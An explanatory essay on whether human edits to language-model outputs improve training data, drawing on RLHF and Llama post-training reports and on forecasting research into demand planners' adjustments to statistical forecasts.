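# Do human edits to model outputs improve or degrade training data?

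## What annotators change in model outputs, and how the changes are used

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and it writes by choosing one token after another. Developers first train it on an enormous body of text, which makes it fluent but not very good at following instructions. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) reproduces an early failure in which a user asked a GPT model to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, and the model replied with a similar request, to explain the theory of gravity. Developers therefore train the model again on material that people have written, ranked or corrected, a stage called post-training.

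Some training data consists of model outputs that people have edited. An edit may correct a false date or only replace one good sentence with another, so editing may not always improve the data. Both kinds of change enter the training data in the same form.

Much of today's practice is based on a method described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into a model that follows instructions. The researchers hired about 40 contractors as annotators, people who write, rank, label or correct outputs to make training data. The annotators wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Prompts paired with answers to imitate are called demonstration data, and training on them is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This dataset had about 13,000 prompts. For some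 33,000 prompts, annotators then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. The researchers used these rankings, called preference data, to train a reward model, a separate model that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a number, which is higher for answers that annotators would prefer. Finally, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. Annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

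Annotators in that recipe either wrote answers from scratch or ranked finished ones. Editing falls between the two and now happens at several stages of the process.

### Where people edit

One way annotators use edits is to create demonstration data, starting from the model's attempt instead of a blank page. In *SFT*, a documentation page from the annotation company Scale AI, a task consists of a prompt, a model response and a human-written response, which the company calls optimal.

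Annotators also edit outputs after ranking them. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of how it built its Llama 3 models, describes annotators who compared two answers, recorded how strongly they preferred one, and then improved the preferred answer, either by editing it directly or by telling the model what to fix. For part of the data, Meta therefore had three answers ranked from best to worst as edited, chosen, and rejected. The sample record in Scale AI's *RLHF*, a companion page on ranking tasks, has the same structure and keeps both texts, storing the rewrite as a field attached to the response it replaces.

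Meta also had annotators edit messages mid-conversation when training its models to use tools such as a search engine. Annotators compared two candidate messages at each step. If both had major problems, the annotator edited one, and the conversation continued from the edited message. Because that message became part of the context for every later turn, the edit could improve or degrade the rest of the conversation.

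Some edits come from people using a model for their own purposes rather than from hired annotators. Someone asks a writing assistant for an email, fixes the draft and sends it; the product's logs hold the draft and, if the company records it, the final version. Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, tried to infer a user's unstated preferences from edits like these. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, argue that such edits should be of reasonable quality because the user has a stake in the result. That is plausible, though a user also stops editing once the text is good enough for their purpose, and may have habits that nobody else shares.

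Misra and colleagues' notation suits all of these cases. The prompt, with any documents that come with it, is *x*. The model's original output is *y*, and the edited output is *y'*. If the person changes nothing, *y'* = *y* and the edit is empty.

### One edit, three uses

Suppose a prompt gives a library's opening hours (Monday to Friday 9 to 6, Saturday 10 to 4) and asks for a sentence telling a visitor when the library closes on Saturday.

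- Original output, *y*: "The library closes at 6 on Saturday."
- Edited output, *y'*: "The library closes at 4 on Saturday."

The simplest use of this edit is as an SFT target. The developer throws *y* away and trains the model to produce *y'*, by minimizing

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta\left(y'_t \mid x,\, y'_{<t}\right)$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and π stands for the model. *T* is the number of tokens in *y'*, *y'* with the subscript *t* is the token in position *t*, and the subscript *<t* marks all the tokens before it. The whole expression after "log" is the probability the model gives to the token in position *t*, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token adds nothing to the loss if its probability is 1 and a lot if it is improbable. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of his course on post-training that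 developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum so that the model learns to write responses rather than prompts.

If each word is one token and the model gives each of the six unchanged words a probability of 0.9, each of those words adds about 0.1 to the loss. If the model gives "4" a probability of 0.05, that word adds 3.0. Most of the training signal therefore comes from the correction, as the developer wants. But any other word the model did not expect would contribute just as much, including a wrong word, or "shuts" in place of "closes".

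The edit can also serve as preference data, with *y'* ranked above *y*. A reward model can then train on it through the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability:

$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y') - r(x,y))}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge who has seen the prompt *x* prefers *y'* to *y*. The function *r* is the reward model, so *r*(*x*, *y'*) is the score it gives the edited answer; *e* is the base of natural logarithms; and σ, the logistic function, squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, and it falls as the reward model scores *y'* further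 above *y*. (Direct preference optimization, DPO, skips the reward model and widens the gap between the two answers in the language model's own probabilities.)

The pair preserves the editor's judgment of what was wrong in the original. SFT loses that judgment, as *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (2024) points out, because *y* does not appear in its formula. But a preference shows only that one answer was judged better than the other, and Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both may be wrong. Judges also disagree about which answer is better; Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another about 73% of the time. An edit usually has no second judge, so the only evidence that *y'* is better than *y* is the judgment of the person who wrote *y'*.

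Finally, a developer can use the size of the edit as a training penalty. Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Counted in words, the distance from *y* to *y'* is 1, or 0.14 after dividing by the seven words of the original. The developer can train a model to predict this distance and then use reinforcement learning to reduce it, on the reasoning that a better draft needs less fixing. Misra and colleagues analyzed this method mathematically but found it too hard to implement for their experiments, where they used edit distance mainly as a metric.

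This measure is crude because it counts rewording along with factual corrections. If the annotator had written "On Saturday we close at 4", the distance would have been 7 and the cost 1.0, even though the factual correction would have been the same.

### Three questions to ask of an edit

Whether edits improve training data depends on the answers to three separate questions:

1. Is *y'* better than *y*?
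2. Is a model trained on *y'* better than one trained on *y*?
3. Is the edit worth more than a cheaper alternative, such as another sample from the model or a revision by a model?

To tell whether an edit improved an output, we need the original text, the edited text and a measure of quality. Forecasting researchers, who ask the same question about human changes to statistical forecasts, call the difference in quality "value added", and it can be negative. For example, an annotator editing an answer about a library's hours can correct the closing time but introduce an error in the day. Annotators may also rewrite a sentence that was already fine to suit their own taste. An editor who knows that the library is closed this Saturday for repairs may add that fact, which helps the visitor but trains the model to state things it cannot see in the prompt. Workers who expect a supervisor to look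 for changes may make one only to show that they did some work.

Edits that improve a text may not improve a model trained on them. Misra and colleagues had one language model write summaries and a second play the user, making 20,000 edits to fit preferences that the first model never saw, such as bullet points and brevity. They trained the first model on the edits by SFT and, separately, by DPO, then measured how much the simulated user still changed in 200 new summaries. Before training, the simulated user made 0.95 changes per token in the draft. SFT lowered this to 0.54, but DPO on the same edits raised it to 1.08. On a second task, writing emails, both methods helped, and DPO helped more. The rate fell from 0.51 before training to 0.42 with SFT and 0.34 with DPO.

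The same edits can therefore improve or damage a model, depending on how the developer uses them. DPO itself may have caused some of the damage. The models it produced tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers trimmed the repetition before scoring. The user was also a language model with a fixed list of preferences, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of human edits. The untrained model is only a stand-in for a model trained on *y*, though a fair one because the untrained model wrote every *y*.

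In another version of the summary task, the simulated user applied only some of its preferences each time. These partial edits should still improve a text, yet SFT on them barely changed the cost (0.93 against 0.94), with wide variation between runs. The paper's theory accounts for this. If an editor turns any draft into the ideal answer with probability at least γ, then the distance between the distributions of edited and ideal answers is at most (1 − γ) times the distance for the original answers. With γ at 0.8, at most a fifth of the gap remains. With γ at 0.1, nine tenths of it may remain, and the guarantee for SFT keeps an error term of that kind however many edits the developer collects. The proof assumes that editors are more likely to change a worse answer into a better one than the reverse. Whether this holds for human editors is an empirical question, the same one as whether *y'*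 beats *y*.

Developers' budgets force them to compare human edits with cheaper alternatives. In the synthetic-data chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert estimates that a single piece of human preference data costs a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten, while a judgment from an AI model costs less than a cent. An edit takes more typing than a ranking and presumably costs more. One alternative is rejection sampling. For its SFT data, Meta typically sampled between 10 and 30 answers to each prompt and used the reward model to pick the best. Another is to have a model revise its own answer. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, the model rewrites its answer to fit one written principle after another, and the developer trains on the final version.

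Lambert says model-written answers have largely replaced human-written ones in demonstration data, except for some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models now write better answers than most people can supply at scale. For preference data, he reports that academic studies find AI judgments about as good as human ones, but leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive advantage. His rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI preference data has little noise but more bias. This rule is rough, since he also lists biases in human rankings, including a preference for long or flattering answers. An edit is part demonstration and part preference, so Lambert's account of each doesn't settle how useful edits are as training data.

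In the library example, whether the edit is worth its price depends on how often the model already gets the closing time right. If it does so in eight samples out of ten, a second sample and a check against the posted hours will usually produce *y'* at almost no cost. The annotator's edit was correct, and a model might well learn from it, but the developer paid more than necessary. If every sample gives the wrong time, the reward model has no good answer to select, so the correction has to come from a person or a stronger model.

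## Demand planners who adjust statistical forecasts

Companies that make or sell goods need to know how much of each product customers will buy next week or next month. Forecasting software produces an initial forecast from past sales, usually with a simple method such as exponential smoothing, which averages them and gives recent periods more weight. A demand planner, the employee in charge of these forecasts, may then change the number because a promotion is coming, a competitor has run out of stock, or it just looks wrong. The company stores both versions, so anyone can check which was closer once the sales are in.

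Researchers have tens of thousands of cases in which a demand planner changed a statistical forecast, believing the change would improve it, and later sales showed whether it did. Edits to summaries or emails can't be checked against sales figures.

### Forecast value added

Forecasters score a change by its forecast value added (FVA), the error of the baseline minus the error of the adjusted forecast:

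$$\text{FVA} = |B - A| - |F - A|$$

*B* is the baseline, *F* is the forecast after the planner's change, and *A* is actual sales. A positive result means the change helped. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, uses this convention. It also requires that both errors refer to the same product, forecast date and horizon, and that the company keep the forecast from every stage of the process.

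In an example from Fildes and Goodwin's *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (2007), the software forecasts 600 units, the planner raises this to 650, and actual sales are 580. The software's forecast is off by 20 units and the planner's by 70, so the adjustment's value added is −50 units. As a share of actual sales, the errors are 3.45% and 12.07%, and the value added is −8.62 percentage points.

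This planner moved the forecast away from actual demand, which always increases the error. An adjustment reduces the error only if it moves the forecast toward actual demand by less than twice the original error. The original forecast was 600 units and actual demand was 580, so cutting the forecast to 570 would have reduced the error from 20 units to 10, cutting it to 560 would have left the error unchanged, and cutting it to 540 would have doubled it to 40.

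Analysts express forecast errors as percentages so that they can average over products that sell by the thousand and by the dozen. The usual average is the mean absolute percentage error. A forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%, but one that is too high has no such limit. If sales are 10 and the forecast was 60, the error is 500%. A few bad overestimates can therefore dominate the mean, so careful studies also report the median.

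### Four companies

Fildes and Goodwin studied four companies in Britain: a drug company, a food manufacturer, a maker of household cleaning products and a national retailer. They interviewed the forecasters, sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes, and collected over 60,000 forecasts, each with the software's number, the final number and the actual sales. The most detailed tables are in an earlier working paper by Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*.

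Planners at the three manufacturers adjusted 63%, 92% and 61% of their forecasts, according to the working paper. Fildes and Goodwin report an average of 75%, which can only describe these manufacturers. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 person-hours. The retailer's planners, who had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week, changed 14% in one product group and 8% in another. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, planners adjusted only 19% of all forecasts.

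At the three manufacturers, adjustments lowered the mean error by 3.6 percentage points. The gain was modest because upward changes made the forecasts substantially worse, which offset part of the large improvement from downward changes.

| Planner's change | Number of forecasts | Mean error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34% |
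| Manufacturers, downward | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 21% |

Fildes and Goodwin write that without the upward changes the manufacturers' gain would have been over 20 points. That figure matches the gain on the downward changes alone. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, with the upward ones returned to their statistical baselines, the gain would be about 9 points, still more than double the gain the planners achieved.

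The manufacturers' upward changes raised the mean error but lowered the median. A typical upward change therefore helped a little, but a small number of very bad ones more than cancelled the benefit. The planners were generally right about which products needed a higher forecast, but they raised the forecasts roughly twice as much as they should have. The software's forecasts for these products were typically about 10% too low, and the planners' changes left them about 9% too high. The forecasts they lowered went from typically 14% too high to about 2% too low.

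The manufacturers' larger changes were also more likely to be in the right direction. Among upward changes, 55% of the smaller half and 74% of the larger half went in the right direction. For downward changes, the figures were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin explain this by saying that planners need courage to make a large change, since senior managers will notice if it goes wrong, so they make one only when they have good information. Fildes and Goodwin regard small changes as mostly a waste of time. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), the published version of the study, makes the stronger claim that small changes often damaged accuracy.

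The damage was probably slight, though. In the 2006 working paper, the researchers tested what would happen if the companies cancelled the smallest half of all changes. On later data set aside for testing, the manufacturers' median error went from 21.7% to 20.0% for upward changes and from 18.3% to 18.4% for downward ones. Most of the harm came from large upward changes, which a rule against small changes would not prevent.

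A planner also scores zero on forecast value added for leaving a forecast alone, even a very inaccurate one. The forecasts that the manufacturers' planners left alone had a low median error (13.6%) but a mean error of 60.5%. Repeating the previous month's sales would have given a mean error of 37.5% on those products. The planners were mostly right to leave these forecasts alone, but they missed a few very large errors.

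### Why the retailer's changes looked so bad

The retailer's upward changes doubled the mean error, and 83% of them were too large or in the wrong direction. A demand forecast is normally the most likely level of sales. Fildes and Goodwin found that the retailer's planners were often estimating how much stock the shops needed, which was a level that sales had only a small chance of exceeding. If the software forecast 500 units, a planner might enter 550 to keep the shelves full in all but the busiest weeks. That may be a sensible amount to order, but it is usually too high as a forecast of sales.

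This explains much of the retailer's poor record but doesn't fully excuse it. The planners called their numbers forecasts, so other managers could mistake them for expected sales. They had never worked out how much risk of running out was acceptable, or checked whether their changes left the shops with too much stock.

Later experiments suggest that the confusion is common and hard to prevent. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier work in which forecasters raised their estimates after seeing a high target for product availability, even though researchers had told them to predict the most likely demand and paid them for accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, with 313 participants, most of them experienced forecasters, the effect was stronger during sales promotions.

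The retailer's software was also less accurate, on average, than a "naive" forecast, which assumes that next week's sales will equal last week's. The naive forecast beat the planners' adjusted numbers as well. The planners' downward changes had positive value added, but partly because they corrected errors that a simpler method would not have made. Value added is measured against a baseline, so human changes look better when the baseline is poor.

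### A reanalysis of six datasets

Four companies are a small sample, but *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) applied the same analysis to public data from six studies, covering about 147,000 forecasts. Adjustments reduced bias and error for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to do harm, while downward adjustments, especially large ones, usually helped.

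Planners who improve the forecasts for just over half of their products do slightly better than they would by guessing. A small random change to a single forecast reduces its error about half the time, but over many months random changes add to the average error. Planners who only guessed would therefore be expected to improve the forecasts for fewer than half of their products.

The improvement rate varied widely between datasets, from 37.5% to 77.5% for bias and from 16.5% to 84.4% for accuracy, according to Fahimnia and colleagues, who cite a 2023 preprint of the reanalysis. A company that wants to know whether its own planners help has to measure their results, because the average for other companies is a poor guide to any one company.

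The best argument for letting people change a forecast is that they know things the software doesn't, such as next month's promotions. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence that planners made good use of such information. *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added* (Doherty, 2024) quotes a passage from their preprint reporting that planners responded more to the current forecast, the last error and their own last adjustment, all of which were already on their screens. One adjustment tended to lead to another in the same direction. The last error is a poor guide if it was mostly due to chance, and the software has usually taken past sales into account already.

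None of the six datasets recorded why planners made their changes, so the researchers had to infer the reasons from statistical patterns. Some planners may have had good information that the datasets didn't include.

### Why people make changes that don't help

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the bad upward changes mainly to optimism. They think planners expect too much from promotions, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing. The difference between upward and downward changes fits this explanation. The 2006 working paper also tested a rival explanation, that planners were right about a promotion's effect but expected it a month too early. If so, planners should rarely make two wrong-direction changes in a row. But when the manufacturers' planners made an upward change just after a wrong-direction one, it was also in the wrong direction 43% of the time.

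Other evidence counts against optimism as a general trait. In *Information use in supply chain forecasting* (Fildes, Goodwin and Onkal, 2015), participants adjusted a baseline forecast using information about a coming promotion, and they consistently underestimated the promotion's effect. Perhaps the optimism in companies comes from the sales department rather than the planner. It may also not be optimism at all, since a planner who would rather have spare stock than empty shelves makes the same changes as an optimist. In a survey that Fahimnia and colleagues cite, 64% of forecasters considered under-forecasting more costly than over-forecasting, and the drug company in the four-company study preferred to over-forecast.

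A second cause is that people see patterns in random movements, and laboratory studies support this well. The 2006 working paper reviews experiments in which people adjusted forecasts without having any extra information. In one, by Lim and O'Connor, participants kept adjusting even while a display showed them that the changes were reducing accuracy and costing them money. Similarly, in meetings at the four companies, managers closely studied the latest movement in a sales graph and often ignored older data.

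Yet the latest movement in sales was sometimes a real signal. Planners' changes in the same direction as that movement lowered the median error by 6 points after a rise and by 12 points after a fall. Changes in the opposite direction made little difference to the error.

Fildes and Goodwin also suggest that because adjusting forecasts takes skill and effort, planners come to feel that they can predict sales that are random. This idea, called the illusion of control, comes from psychology, and the company data do not test it directly.

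The evidence that planners make changes to show they are working is mostly anecdotal. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts early in the agenda, then accept the rest unchanged once they are tired and feel they have done enough. The many tiny adjustments in the data are consistent with this explanation, but a planner who has heard an unreliable rumor might also move the forecast a little just in case.

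In Fildes and Goodwin's survey, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies that Fildes and Goodwin observed did so effectively. According to the working paper, planners at those four companies could not easily see past errors or tell whether their earlier changes had helped.

### Correcting the planners' changes

If planners make the same mistakes repeatedly, a company can correct for them. Fildes and colleagues report in their 2025 reanalysis that this debiasing improved the adjusted forecasts. The 2006 working paper shows in detail how such a correction can work.

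The simplest method is to average the software's forecast and the planner's, which cuts every change in half. In the example above, the forecast becomes 625 instead of 650 and the error falls from 70 units to 45. This helps when planners overreact, but it also halves good changes.

A better method estimates from past data how much weight the planners' changes deserve:

$$\text{corrected forecast} = a \times \text{baseline} + b \times \text{planner's change}$$

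A regression finds the values of *a* and *b* that would have worked best on past forecasts. If *a* were 1 and *b* were 0.4, the planner's increase of 50 units would count as 20 and the forecast would be 620. The researchers estimated separate weights for upward and downward changes at each company. They used about 80% of the data to estimate the weights and tested them on the remaining, later forecasts.

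| Median error in the test data | Baseline | Planner | Average of the two | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, upward | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, downward | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 11.8% |

The regression helped most at the retailer, where the planners' numbers were furthest from sales. Even the retailer's upward changes, which did so much harm when used uncorrected, contained some information, since the corrected forecasts beat the baseline. The manufacturers' downward changes left little to correct because they were already about the right size. Averaging seemed to do better on those changes, but the researchers traced that gain to just one of the three companies. For the manufacturers' upward changes, the regression cut the mean error from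 42.5% to 32.9%, compared with 32.3% for the baseline, so by that measure it removed the harm from the planners' changes but did not improve on the baseline.

Planners who know that a formula will shrink their changes may put in less effort or exaggerate to get the number they want, and their biases may shift over time. Still, later work supports the general idea of correcting planners' adjustments. Van Hove (2024), in *A Planner-centric Approach to Judgmental Forecasting*, reports that when Brau and colleagues tested a system that learns a planner's biases and corrects for them, it beat ordinary adjustment in the laboratory and in most of their field data.

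Another option is to ask planners only for the judgments they make well. *Light-touch forecasting* (2025) covers more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions at two companies. Planners were good at choosing the direction of a change and the size of downward changes, but poor at choosing the size of upward ones. The researchers designed a method that relies on these strengths. It was about as accurate as traditional methods, and in an online experiment it reduced planning time by 38%.

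### Changes to machine-learning forecasts

The software in the four-company study was old-fashioned and badly tuned. Machine-learning systems can use prices, holidays and weather, which leaves planners with less to add. *Evaluating human behaviour in response to AI recommendations for judgemental forecasting* (Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl, 2022) examined 30 million machine-learning forecasts at a large European retailer, one for each product, store and day. Planners commonly made large upward changes, which were often inaccurate. Large downward changes were rarer but more accurate. On average, the planners' changes did not improve accuracy.

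Planners can still help in some conditions. *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction* (Revilla, Saenz and colleagues, 2023) compared different levels of human involvement in forecasts for about 1,900 products that a consumer-goods company supplied to a Chinese online retailer. People helped most with long-range forecasts when demand was fairly predictable. They helped least, and could do harm, with short-range forecasts when demand was erratic. This fits the evidence that people see patterns in noise, because the latest jump in sales is more likely to be chance when demand is erratic.

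Planners' adjustments also depend on whether they believe a forecast comes from AI. McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and followed a multinational retailer as it replaced a traditional model with an AI system, collecting about 575,000 observations. Planners reacted more strongly to an error when they believed it came from AI, even if the two systems performed equally well. The researchers think people expect more of AI and are more disappointed when it fails. Planners made smaller changes as the system improved, so they did notice the improvement.

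Language models may take over more of the planner's job, because they can also reason about context. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order with advice from a language model, and they departed from that advice mostly after sudden jumps in demand. In summer, for example, they ordered fewer blazers than the model recommended, and as autumn approached they ordered more. People improved on what the model achieved alone, but they did so through the same kind of reasoning that gave the model its advantage over standard inventory formulas.

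### Accuracy and profit

A more accurate demand forecast doesn't always make a company more money. Lokad's *Show me the money*, an article from a company that sells supply-chain software, gives an example. The software forecasts 50 units, a meeting raises this to 55, and 55 turns out to be closer. But the supplier has a minimum order size, so the company would have ordered the same amount either way. The change had positive value added because it improved accuracy, but the company paid for a meeting that didn't affect its order. *When Does an Added Planning Capability Create Operational Value?* (2026) argues more generally that a better prediction has value only if it changes a decision and the outcome of that decision.

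Doherty, who works for Lokad, has two further objections to forecast value added. The first is that it can't distinguish insight from luck. If a marketing manager raises a forecast because of a new slogan, and sales rise because a rival has run out of stock, the manager still gets the credit. The second is that people will game the score once managers use it to judge them, for example by making needless changes to look useful.

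The objection about luck is right for any single change, and even a long record doesn't show that a planner's reasons were correct. But luck should even out over thousands of changes, and a company deciding whether to keep its planners mainly needs to know whether their changes help. Gaming is a more serious problem, because a planner could raise their score by picking the easy cases. Making random changes is a poor way to do so, since they lose accuracy in the long run. *Phorecaster365* gives a related warning about comparing reviewers, since managers may give the hard cases to particular people.

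*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores that bears more directly on the objection about profit. The chain's merchants could change the forecasts that went into its inventory algorithm for some products but not for others. Profits were 4.92% higher on average for the products where they could make changes.

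The appendix to the study also shows how a human change can add information and noise at once. Let ε be the algorithm's error (its forecast minus actual demand) and η the merchant's change. The error of the final forecast is then ε + η, and its variance, which measures how widely the errors scatter, is

$$\text{var}(\varepsilon + \eta) = \text{var}(\varepsilon) + \text{var}(\eta) + 2\,\text{cov}(\varepsilon, \eta)$$

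The second term, var(η), is the noise the changes add, and it is never negative. The covariance is negative if merchants tend to lower forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. The changes reduce the scatter only if the covariance is negative and twice its size is larger than the added noise. In the experiment, the added noise was 2,361 and the covariance was −2,065, so the total fell by 1,768. A merchant with real knowledge could still have made the forecasts worse with changes that were too large or too erratic.

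Kesavan and colleagues also found that merchants' changes raised profits more on products from large suppliers than on those from small ones, although accuracy improved by about the same amount. On products with growing sales, where the algorithm presumably had less history to learn from, the changes cut the mean squared error by more than half, while on established products they made almost no difference. Nearly all of the gain in profit came from the fifth of the 17,476 products that had earned the most gross profit in the previous year. On some of the less profitable products, the changes slightly reduced profits.

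## Meta's Llama models: from handwritten answers to edited ones

Developers of language models have no sales figures to check edits against, so they have to decide in advance how far to trust their annotators. Meta changed its approach between two generations of its Llama models and described both approaches in detail in its reports.

### From writing answers to choosing them

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the second generation of Llama models, describes annotators who wrote both a prompt and its ideal answer. The researchers got better results from several thousand of these carefully written examples than from millions from outside sources, and they stopped collecting at 27,540. They also found that data from different annotation companies produced markedly different models.

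To check quality, Meta's researchers compared handwritten answers with answers from the model trained on such data, using 180 examples. They were surprised that the model's answers were often competitive, and Meta moved more of its annotation effort to preferences. The sample was small, and the report gives no win rate. Thomas Scialom, who was responsible for the annotation budget, made a stronger claim in a July 2024 interview on the Latent Space podcast. He said he had planned to buy another 100,000 handwritten answers, but the model's answers were better most of the time in an evaluation a few weeks into the project.

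Meta justified the switch by arguing that people judge writing better than they produce it. Annotators vary in skill, and a model that imitates them learns their poor answers along with their good ones and can't write better than the best of them. Scialom says he is terrible at writing haiku but can tell which of two he prefers. Annotators who choose between answers can therefore help train a model that writes better than they do.

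Meta then collected more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, with no editing step. But when both answers are bad, choosing between them doesn't produce a good one. In the safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of comparisons.

### The editing step in Llama 3

Scialom says the post-training of Llama 3 used almost no human-written answers. Llama 2 wrote the first examples, because he expected new ones from annotators to be worse. Annotators later corrected some of the model's answers. If both of the model's attempts at a programming task were very bad, for instance, the annotator would correct the better one. Scialom describes this as getting the model out of a "local minimum", a state it can't leave by small improvements.

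The compare-then-edit procedure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* is broader, because annotators could also improve an answer that was already good. The two answers came from different models, which could differ in their training, and annotators rated the chosen one on a four-level scale from marginally to significantly better. Meta says only that "a portion" of the data has a third, edited answer. It breaks the comparisons down by subject (82% were general English) and by length, but not by whether they include an edited answer.

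Meta also doesn't say how often annotators typed the changes themselves and how often they told the model what to fix, and it gave both kinds of edit the same rank. The difference may matter. *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, a 2026 paper on revision, reports that people benefited from revising their answers, while language models' revisions failed. Meta's models at least had an annotator's feedback to work from, but a model that rewrites a whole answer can also change parts the annotator never mentioned.

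To train the reward model, Meta put the prompt and its two or three answers in a single row of data, in random order. It doesn't print a formula for three ranked answers, but the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry loss adds up the three possible pairs:

$$L = -\log\sigma(s_e - s_c) - \log\sigma(s_c - s_r) - \log\sigma(s_e - s_r)$$

The reward model gives the edited answer the score $s_e$, the chosen one $s_c$ and the rejected one $s_r$. Two of the three loss terms fall as $s_e$ rises, so if the annotator adds a mistake while editing, two comparisons still train the reward model to score the edited answer higher.

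Edits probably reached the language model largely through the reward model's scores. Llama 3's SFT data consisted mostly of synthetic answers and answers picked by rejection sampling. For example, if editors tended to add caveats, the reward model could have selected cautious answers to many prompts whose answers nobody had edited. Meta also used the latest batches of preference data directly in DPO.

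### Whether the edited answer belongs first

Annotators edit answers to improve them, so ranking the edited version first is a reasonable default. But Meta doesn't report testing it in its main account of post-training or its account of the vision models. In the one experiment it reports on the three-answer format, putting the answers in one row made training more efficient without reducing accuracy. Meta could have tested the edits by training one reward model with them and another without, or by showing a second annotator the edited and chosen answers without saying which was which. Either test would have cost a small fraction of what Meta had spent on preference data, which Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, estimated in 2024 at $10 million to $20 million or more, partly from rumors.

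Some such edits have brought no measured improvement. In *Distilling Examples into Task Instructions* (2026), five annotators revised lists of criteria and written descriptions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had produced to help a model classify business conversations. The researchers then scored the classifications made with each version. Three annotators' edits to the lists improved the scores, and a fourth's left them about the same. Four annotators' edits to the descriptions improved the scores. Three of the ten sets of edits failed to help, and the largest gain was 2.65%. Five people are too few to establish a general rate, but the result is evidence against assuming that edits always help.

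A second reader can't always tell whether the revised answer is better than the original. Two in-house annotators, one of them a specialist in code and mathematics, compared revised answers with the originals for *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026). They said they couldn't guarantee that the revisions had introduced no new faults, and they marked some examples "unfamiliar".

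Small edits raise a further problem. Llama 3's annotators rated how much better the chosen answer was than the rejected one, but Meta describes no such rating for the edited answer against the chosen one. The Llama 2 results suggest that it would have been useful. They show how often Meta's reward models agreed with annotators, depending on how strong the annotator's preference was:

| Reward model and test data | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure |
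|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 80.7% | 67.5% | 60.9% | 54.7% |
| Safety | 94.3% | 76.3% | 65.7% | 55.3% |

The reward models did little better than chance on the closest comparisons. An edit that changes one phrase may well produce another close comparison, yet the pair enters the data with a definite ranking. Meta did discard pairs of similar answers, which may have removed some of these cases.

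A developer can also account for doubt about a pair in its training label. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, describes a reward model trained toward target probabilities of 0.999 for the most trusted pairs and 0.5 for trusted ties. A target of *p* corresponds to a gap of ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) between the two scores, which is 6.9 for 0.999 and 1.4 for 0.8. An unchecked edit could reasonably get the 0.8 target. Cohere doesn't say which target it used for its own annotators' rewrites.

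Cohere's experience with mathematics suggests that ranking two answers in the right order matters more than avoiding an occasional error in a text. Its researchers didn't need strict correctness filters for SFT, but they found correctness critical in preference training, where a mistake can lead to the worse answer being marked as the better one. This happens when an edit breaks a correct solution and the edited version is still ranked above the original.

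For its vision models, Meta also used edits to make answers worse. A language model inserted a subtle error, such as the wrong object or an arithmetic mistake, into a good answer, and the edited copy became the rejected answer. This is safer than editing to improve an answer, provided the original was right, because it's easier to make an answer worse on purpose than to be sure of making it better.

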